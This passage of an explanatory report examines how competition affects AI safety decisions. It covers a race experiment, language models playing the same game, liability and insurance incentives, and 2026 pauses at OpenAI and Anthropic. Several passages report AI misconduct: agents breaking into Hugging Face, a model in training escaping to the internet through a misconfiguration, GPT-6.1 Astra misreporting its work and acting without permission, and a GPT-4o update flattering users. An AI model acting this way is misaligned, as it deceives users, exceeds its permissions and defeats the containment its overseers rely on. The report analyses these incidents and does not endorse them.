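In each round, each player chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

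Unsafe moves put only the winner's earnings at risk. The winner's chance of losing everything was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had made unsafe moves in a third of the rounds under the 60% cap would have a 20% chance of losing everything.

These rules make an occasional unsafe move attractive. If both players are safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If only one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step. Even under the 90% cap, the chance of losing everything is only 10%, so that player can expect about 99 points. Unsurprisingly, people in every group often played unsafe.

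Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. Players under the 90% cap did not play safer than those under the 60% cap, and a test of risk preference did not predict players' moves. Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10% group, which played unsafe somewhat more often than the other two. Large changes in risk may therefore matter, even though the difference between 60% and 90% did not.

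Their main findings come from analyses they chose after seeing these results. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.6), which would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 65%.

Some of this association may reflect differences between pairs, because two players who are both inclined to be unsafe will seem to be copying each other. When the analysis accounted for each pair's overall tendency to be unsafe, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these associations shows that one move caused the next.

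The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's opening move. After making an unsafe move themselves, players were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead.

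### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Both of the researchers behind the human experiment were among the co-authors, so this was not an independent check. The team re-analysed the human data and obtained almost the same coefficients. It then compared people with seven models over the first five rounds:

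| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but the pattern behind it is different. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied more among themselves than most of the models did. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, and was almost always unsafe when the cap was low and almost never when it was high.

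Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents that help a company plan its releases might therefore adopt whatever attitude to risk the company wrote into the prompt.

Adding competitors did not consistently make the AI models less safe, though Armstrong and colleagues' theory might lead one to expect that. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the theory.

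It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A player that loses track of the race can produce believable moves without having any strategy.

### What can make repair pay

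Competition can also encourage repair if customers want robust products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells an AI model to other firms, which use it in their own products. If those firms bear the costs of the model's failures, they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally raises the developer's spending on safety. Audits and fines also raise this spending, but may slow the adoption of AI.

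A bank is one such customer. If it expects to lose $5 million a year to hijacked agents with one model and $1 million with another, it should be willing to pay up to $4 million a year more for the second. Its security staff can attack both models before the bank buys one. A person choosing an email assistant has neither the staff nor the time to do this, so this incentive is probably much stronger for products sold to large businesses. The incentive also doesn't protect people who are not customers, such as the owners of the outside systems that test agents broke into.

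Liability can protect outsiders by making the developer pay for harm to them. In the example at the start of this section, a developer that had to pay for all $20 million of harm would choose the $5 million repair. A standard worry is that a company too poor to pay would have little to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of this problem among major AI developers.

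According to the same paper, a bigger obstacle is proving who caused the harm, especially when several AI systems interact. Responsibility can be hard to assign even with one system. When an email assistant is hijacked, a stranger wrote the malicious message, one company trained the model, another may have built the software around it, and the user may have switched off approvals. If a court can't attribute the loss to the developer, the developer has little reason to expect to pay for it.

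Insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit into a regular cost. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that insurers could tie the price of AI liability cover to specific safety practices, as they came to do with cyberattack cover. A developer that repaired known faults would pay less every year, even if nobody sued. Insurers would also collect data on which practices prevent losses and could use it to improve their requirements.

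Brittle systems are hard to insure. Past claims may be a poor predictor of next year's if attackers find a new method, and customers who use the same model can all suffer a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year. If their losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims in most years. If one fault affects them all, it may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week. The insurer would have to hold a large reserve or limit its cover, and might exclude the failures that matter most.

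Damage to its reputation penalizes a company sooner than a court does, but only if people notice the failure and blame the right company. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT, for example, left no trace on the victim's computer.

### When a rival fails in public

A company can gain or lose from a competitor's failure. Suppose a developer has 100 customers and gains 10 more after a rival's widely reported accident. If the accident also makes 4 of its existing customers give up on AI, the developer ends up with 106. If 15 give up, it ends up with 95.

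A developer that profits from a rival's fault has no commercial reason to warn anyone about it, but one that would be better off if the rival repaired the fault has a selfish reason to share what it knows. The same accident can both help and harm a competitor. Waymo gained when Cruise lost its permits, but later faced stricter rules that Cruise's conduct may have helped to bring about.

A company also has less reason to repair its products when its rivals share the blame for its failures. If one hijacked assistant leads the public to distrust all assistants, the company at fault suffers only part of the lost sales, and its rivals suffer the rest. Companies may therefore neglect harm to the industry's reputation unless they agree on common standards or a regulator imposes them.

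Fear of liability and reputational damage can also tempt a company to hide a fault, as penalties can, or make it reluctant to look for faults.

### From simple races to real companies

None of these race models or experiments includes all four premises. The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan include what happens to the competitors but leave out harm to everyone else, and they have no buyers who might misjudge a product. In the human experiment, a player's unsafe moves affected only the two players. These moves put the player's own earnings at risk, took a fraction of a point from the opponent in each round and could make the opponent lose the race. The experiment therefore shows how people take risks in a contest, but not whether they would impose those risks on outsiders.

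The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so Fernández Domingos and Han can't say how much safer people would have been without competition. They suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure, which may be right, but they varied only the level of risk.

Players in these games also know exactly which move is unsafe and what they might lose by making it. In a real company, the security team may consider a fault urgent while the product team thinks it is minor, and neither may know how an attacker would use it. Companies also have many faults to choose from, and a single choice between safe and unsafe can't represent a company that fixes the easy ones within hours but postpones an expensive redesign for years, as one in a race might.

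A long delay alone is weak evidence of a race. KataGo's weakness survived years of repair attempts by a volunteer project with no commercial deadline. Stronger evidence would be records showing that a company knew about a fault, had a workable repair, and postponed it because a competitor was about to launch. It could also help to compare how quickly the same company repairs similar faults shortly before a rival's launch and at quieter times, if outsiders could get the dates.

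## Release and training decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders rarely get such dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published their rules for dangerous models. The two companies are close rivals, and both have described in writing how a competitor's behaviour could change their precautions.

### Exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without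 human help.

A section headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

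The reasoning behind the exception is that a safeguard achieves less when people can use a rival's model instead. Suppose a safeguard would stop 100 criminals from getting help from OpenAI's model, but 90 of them can get the same help from a rival's. The safeguard then keeps only ten of them from getting help, and its drawbacks are as large as before. But if every developer adopted this exception, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it has lowered its safeguards for this reason, so it has probably not used the exception.

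Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that making such promises alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new version promised a delay only if Anthropic considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

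These rules are good evidence that competition limits what a developer will promise, but weaker evidence of what it will do about a particular fault. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, in a post introducing a separate document for regulators (OpenAI (2026)). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is unclear whether the new version will keep the exception for rivals.

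### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a newer and more capable model. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

Both explanations could be true. A program can run more tests in a night than a team can in a month, but some faults emerge only after people have spent a long time with a model. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had become apparent only two months into testing.

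Anthropic took more time to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet that winter. Days before the planned launch, its safety team worried that the model could give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which draws on a Bloomberg article, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei told staff to take as long as they needed to assess the risk. Anthropic was willing to delay the launch, but the model turned out to be less dangerous than feared, so the company never had to decide whether to give up the product.

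Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security.

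This is close to proof that a race delayed a repair. OpenAI knew about the fault and put its schedule first. It also had monitoring software that was a partial remedy, but it was not running the software on those tests. However, the reason for the schedule is unknown. The published exchange doesn't mention a rival's launch, and a company with no competitors also sets deadlines.

Joshua Saxe, of the company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had "focused more on beating its competitors". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, though he added that other companies were not much better. If he is right, competition can't fully explain the problem, since OpenAI's rivals were under similar pressure.

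### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

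OpenAI used the time to better isolate its training systems and attack them to find gaps. It reported "significant costs and delays" to its research, and estimated that the extra monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by 20%. The company said it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its new standards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their training runs until the runs met those standards, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

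The April 2025 rules call for a halt when a model is Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards that model needs. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, but it let some Astra training continue in systems that met the new standards, and it had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. This may have complied with the rules, which allow work to continue once suitable safeguards exist. But OpenAI wrote the standards and judged whether it had met them. Its leaders can overrule its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

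OpenAI also had a reason other than safety to slow down. Astra was so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the same chips to serve paying customers. Nothing shows that this influenced the August decision, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much OpenAI gave up by slowing down. Siddiqui also reports that, at a staff meeting, chief executive Sam Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival labs, though agreement might be hard to reach.

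On September 20, despite the August repairs, a model in training got limited access to the internet by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

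OpenAI's containment had therefore failed again about a month after the company said it had been strengthened, much as new attacks kept beating the repaired versions of KataGo. But detection had improved a great deal since the spring and summer, when staff took weeks to understand that agents were getting online. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)).

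### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had got online. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

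OpenAI cancelled a release but hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier, was still on sale. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

His explanation makes the case less useful as a test of competitive pressure. Customers soon notice when an assistant misreports its work or buys things without asking, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A better test would involve a fault that hurts outsiders and that buyers can't see.

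OpenAI shelved a finished model while it was behind, which makes the decision more impressive. thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear lead among the most capable models at the time, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the weaker team has the most to gain by cutting safety.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months later. To judge how far OpenAI had fixed the faults, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and on new ones that OpenAI had not used during training. Repeated testing can also allow a bad model to pass by luck. If three equally faulty versions each have a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%.

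OpenAI has since tightened its process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring developers to document the risks before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational". OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases.

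### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its own delay, of at least six weeks, on November 30. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

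Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the delays as costly. But Anthropic had updated its best models, Mythos and Fable, only three weeks before the pause, so it already had new versions on sale.

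In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that a full stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Rivals' behaviour is thus still one of his reasons for continuing, much as it is in the two companies' written rules. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

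Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

A delay at one stage can have little effect on the whole because other work goes on. Anthropic, for example, is continuing its smaller-scale research. Similarly, in Gan's model, halving the share of a lab's computing power spent on research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the period he studies only from 18 to 22.1 months. The lab's total computing power keeps growing, so it does the later work faster.

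The estimate suggests that Anthropic gave up little progress, which makes the delay weaker evidence of restraint. It also suggests that a developer can spend six weeks on repairs without losing much progress. The developer could still lose a lot of revenue if customers switch to a rival while they wait.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company first sold shares to the public. Investors did not seem alarmed, though one day's price isn't enough to explain the rise.

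### How much did competition matter?

Both companies made real sacrifices while competing hard, so competitive pressure does not always determine their decisions. Amodei thinks competition can even help. He describes a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is also "very real".

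Such copying has happened at least once. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. But promising to admit evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position. His objection applies better to Amodei's call than to the November delay, which Anthropic imposed only on itself.

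The timing of OpenAI's decisions suggests that embarrassment and scrutiny may have changed its behaviour more than the fault itself did. The two pauses and the cancelled release all came after the Hugging Face break-in had made the company's failures public. When two employees warned of much the same weakness before the break-in, executives kept to the schedule.

Employees may also have influenced these decisions. More than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development (AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Developers compete for employees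 as well as customers, so these doubts give them a reason to hold back.

The same report shows why a company can't be judged by its releases alone, since it may still use a model internally that customers can't. According to IT之家, OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to the internet, company messages, code and infrastructure. Withholding a model from release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does much less to protect against the model itself getting out of control.

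### Faults that companies decide to accept

Companies announce some of the models they hold back, but they rarely disclose the faults they considered tolerable and shipped. If two developers each found 20 serious faults and cancelled a model because of one of them, the public would see one cancelled model from each, even if the first developer had repaired its other 19 faults and the second had shipped them.

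Such decisions occasionally become public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

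Flattery shows up in ordinary conversations, so millions of people were in effect testing for it. Users would not make similar complaints about a weakness that only a skilled attacker can trigger. Independent researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages, and others that could have exposed users' chats. They said the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI says it acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers raised.

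Evaluators with employee-like access could see which faults a company chose to accept and the reasons it gave. Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. How useful they are to outsiders will depend largely on what the companies let them publish.

### Pressure from outside

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

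- Controls inside the company that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The third and fourth layers address a weakness in OpenAI's earlier rules, which let the company judge its own compliance. But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or test method, or require companies to publish the results.

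In Gan's model, if the audits made safety research more productive, the labs would respond by racing faster, cancelling 26% to 34% of the benefit. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Regulators and courts also put pressure on companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry can deter companies from breaking public safety promises. It could also encourage them to promise less, since a policy that allows exceptions in response to rivals' actions is harder to violate than an unconditional commitment.

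On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. If the nonprofits won an order against all five companies, none could get ahead while another held back, which would remove one reason not to slow down. The order would not bind Chinese developers.

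Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the less demanding Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be useful if they spread faster than the warnings about the 2026 break-ins did.

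There is also political pressure against slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But the accord allows for later laws that would make its four layers compulsory.
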